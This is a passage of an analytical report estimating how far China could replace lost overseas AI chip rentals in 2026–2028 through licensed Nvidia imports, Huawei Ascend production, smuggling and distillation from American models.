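Even the small deliveries matter for training. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, a company with 10,000 H200s could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 33 days. A run a hundred times the size of V3's would take the same company more than three years, or about four months with its full allowance of 100,000 H200s.

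Chinese companies have also tried to buy a weaker Nvidia chip that needs no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of their requests, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three buyers. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese customers expect only tens of thousands by early 2027. If the card's TPP is below 4,800, the level at which the 2022 limits began, 300,000 cards would supply at most 90,000 H100e. Nvidia designed the card for single computers, so it would be more useful for inference than for a large training run.

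### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia would produce.

The H100e column below is calculated from the chips' speeds, and rounding makes its total slightly lower than the published one.

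| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, probably Chinese-made | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | HBM, three-quarters of it Chinese-made | 160,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 870,000 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

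Huawei seems to have designed its newest chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, half as much as the older 910C, and is meant for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. Prefill and training both depend more on processing speed than on memory, but some training steps, such as updating the parameters, depend heavily on memory bandwidth. The 950PR is therefore a poor choice for training, although it might help. The chips with HBM provide about as much computing power as 490,000 Nvidia H100s.

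Only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips contain Chinese-made HBM, and these supply around 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks chips using Chinese HBM alone could supply about a million H100e a year by 2028, as CXMT expands production and improves its yields. Huawei could add to that with smuggled memory or more chips like the 950PR. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, will compete with it for the same memory.

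The Council on Foreign Relations, which argued for keeping the controls, reached a similar result using higher chip counts. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026, and still put Huawei's computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. It called these assumptions very aggressive, and the 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate. But Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made exactly 800,000. Analysts had underestimated how many chips Huawei could produce, but Nvidia's output is so large that the comparison barely changed.

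Domestic chips could make up for lost overseas rentals by matching the capacity rented, without matching Nvidia's worldwide production. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so domestic output in 2026 should be around 1.1 million H100e, slightly more than the estimated rentals.

### Running and training models on Ascend chips

Ascend chips are easier to use for inference than for training. A service can divide users' requests among many small groups of chips, and when one chip fails, only its group stops. In a large training run, thousands of chips must exchange results at every step for weeks, so a fault in one chip or a bug in the communication software can halt them all.

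DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The main weakness was probably software. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which has been in use since 2007, and Huawei's through CANN, which is much less mature. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites DeepSeek's own tests, in which Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. That was close to what would be expected from its specifications, so a single chip works reasonably well, but it is difficult to make thousands of them work together.

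By the end of 2026, Huawei plans to ship a system called a SuperPoD that connects 8,192 Ascend 950 chips through one fast network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's Blackwell racks. One SuperPoD would supply about 4,100 H100e. At V3's efficiency, it could repeat V3's training in four weeks and V4-Pro's pre-training in eleven. It may not sustain that efficiency, because distant chips share connections that can become congested. Mixture-of-experts models such as V3 send a lot of data between chips, so congestion could slow them considerably. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how bad the congestion is.

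DeepSeek's V4 is the best-known model linked to Huawei's Ascend chips. Hours after V4's release, Huawei said that V4-Flash, the smaller version, was partly trained on its chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. This is consistent with the traces of Nvidia Blackwells in V4-Flash's parameters, since those traces come from the chips that generated the model's starting values. DeepSeek could have pre-trained the model on Blackwells and used Ascends for some of the later stages. Huawei has a commercial reason to advertise its role, and it did not say how much of the training ran on its chips.

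Huawei made a much broader claim about inference, saying that its whole line of large Ascend systems could run V4. The South China Morning Post, which reported the claim, added that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

Some models have been trained entirely on Chinese hardware. According to Blablová and Rahman, the first was Spark 3.5, from the speech-recognition company iFlytek, in January 2024. iFlytek followed it a year later with a reasoning model, Spark X1. Huawei has also trained models on several thousand of its own chips. These models show that training on Huawei's Ascend chips is possible, but none of the Chinese models that came closest to the American frontier in 2026 is known to have been trained that way.

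### A forecast that expected more H200s

One forecast of the compute China would acquire in 2026 had a median of 320,000 B300 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.4 H100 equivalents per B300, that is about 770,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 360,000 to 1.4 million. The forecaster expected about 60% of this compute to come from legally imported H200s, about 25% from Huawei's domestic production, and the rest from smuggling and Ascend chips made illegally abroad.

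| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 460,000 | About 80,000 sold in the August–October quarter |
| Huawei | 190,000 | 880,000 |

The forecast was roughly right that Washington would license enough H200s, but too high on how many Beijing would let in. It was also far too low on Huawei chips. Much of that error comes from the 950PR, which avoids the HBM shortage that the forecaster expected to limit production. The Huawei underestimate outweighs the H200 overestimate, so the total could end up above the forecast's median. But China will have got more chips designed for inference and fewer suited to training than the forecast implied.

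### Distillation

A developer short of chips can also reduce the training it needs. A model learning to reason by reinforcement learning may try each question dozens of times, and most of the attempts are wasted. With distillation, the developer instead buys a good answer from a stronger model and trains on it. The stronger model runs on its owner's chips, so the developer is in effect using American compute in a way the remote-access rule does not cover.

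Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to teach a model a narrow skill. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each example was 4,000 tokens long, one training pass would take about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, or 15 hours on a single H100 at V3's speed. The project needed so little compute because Alibaba had already pre-trained the model, and this kind of distillation does not replace pre-training.

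Chinese companies have since automated the process. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages, and researchers at the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

The US government accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models, or training on their answers, on an industrial scale. The accusation was in line with Anthropic's and OpenAI's complaints about Moonshot. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property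 theft but made no firm commitments. Distillation is legal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

A developer nearing the frontier can buy fewer useful answers from other companies' models and has to discover more through its own experiments. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

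Distillation is also a weak replacement for rented chips, because Chinese developers were already distilling when they had those chips. Even if distillation cuts the compute a model needs to a third, a developer that loses half its chips can train only half as much as before, unless it finds a way to distil more. American companies' safeguards have been making that harder.

### How long replacement would take

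Smuggling could grow as well, but it would be an expensive way to replace a million H100e. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. At that price, a million H200s would cost 750 billion yuan, or over $100 billion. By comparison, Tencent's capital spending was 81 billion yuan in the third quarter, which was unusually high. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries should also make smuggling harder.

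The table compares the main substitutes with the estimated million H100e of rentals.

| Source | Chips | H100e | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 | Beijing's approval |
| RTX PRO 5500s for the three largest buyers | 150,000 to 300,000 | At most 45,000 to 90,000 | Nvidia's production |
| Huawei chips with HBM, 2026 output | 750,000 | 490,000 | Memory supply, software |
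| Huawei chips without HBM, 2026 output | 750,000 | 380,000 | Designed for inference |
| Smuggled chips, at the 2025 rate | 280,000 a year | 480,000 a year | Price, enforcement |

Adding up the last column would exaggerate how much of the lost compute China can replace. Huawei would have made its chips even if the rentals had continued, and Chinese companies would have used both. China could therefore regain its old level of compute and still have less than it would have had with the rentals.

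China could replace the lost capacity fairly quickly. If it lost a million H100e of rentals at once, domestic production at the 2026 rate would replace them in about eleven months. If Beijing released the Hong Kong chips, and there really are 600,000 of them, domestic production would replace the rest in four to five months. Production could slow in 2027, however, once the foreign HBM runs out.

Replacing the rentals with chips suited to training would take much longer without imports. Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM would have to almost triple each year to rise from 120,000 H100e in 2026 to a million in 2028. At that rate, the chips made from January 2027 would total a million H100e around late summer 2028, but they could replace the rentals only if Huawei's software were good enough for training by then.

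Developers may not need to wait that long, because not all the rented chips were used for training. ChinaTalk estimated all training in China at only 128,000 H100e. A company that owns Nvidia chips can move its inference to Ascends and use the Nvidia chips for training, as Beijing has asked. Tencent and ByteDance are well placed to do this. Moonshot relies more on rented chips, so it would have to find an Nvidia cluster inside China or get permission to import one.

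If China lost its overseas rentals, it looks unlikely to reach the computing power it would have had with them for at least a year. Without the rentals, the Institute for Progress's forecast has China's compute growing from 3.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in October 2026 to 6 million by the end of 2027. At a steady pace, China would pass its old total of 4.6 million, which included rentals, in about six months. But at the end of 2027 it would still be 2.8 million H100e short of the forecast with rentals, a gap more than three times what Huawei was expected to make in 2026.
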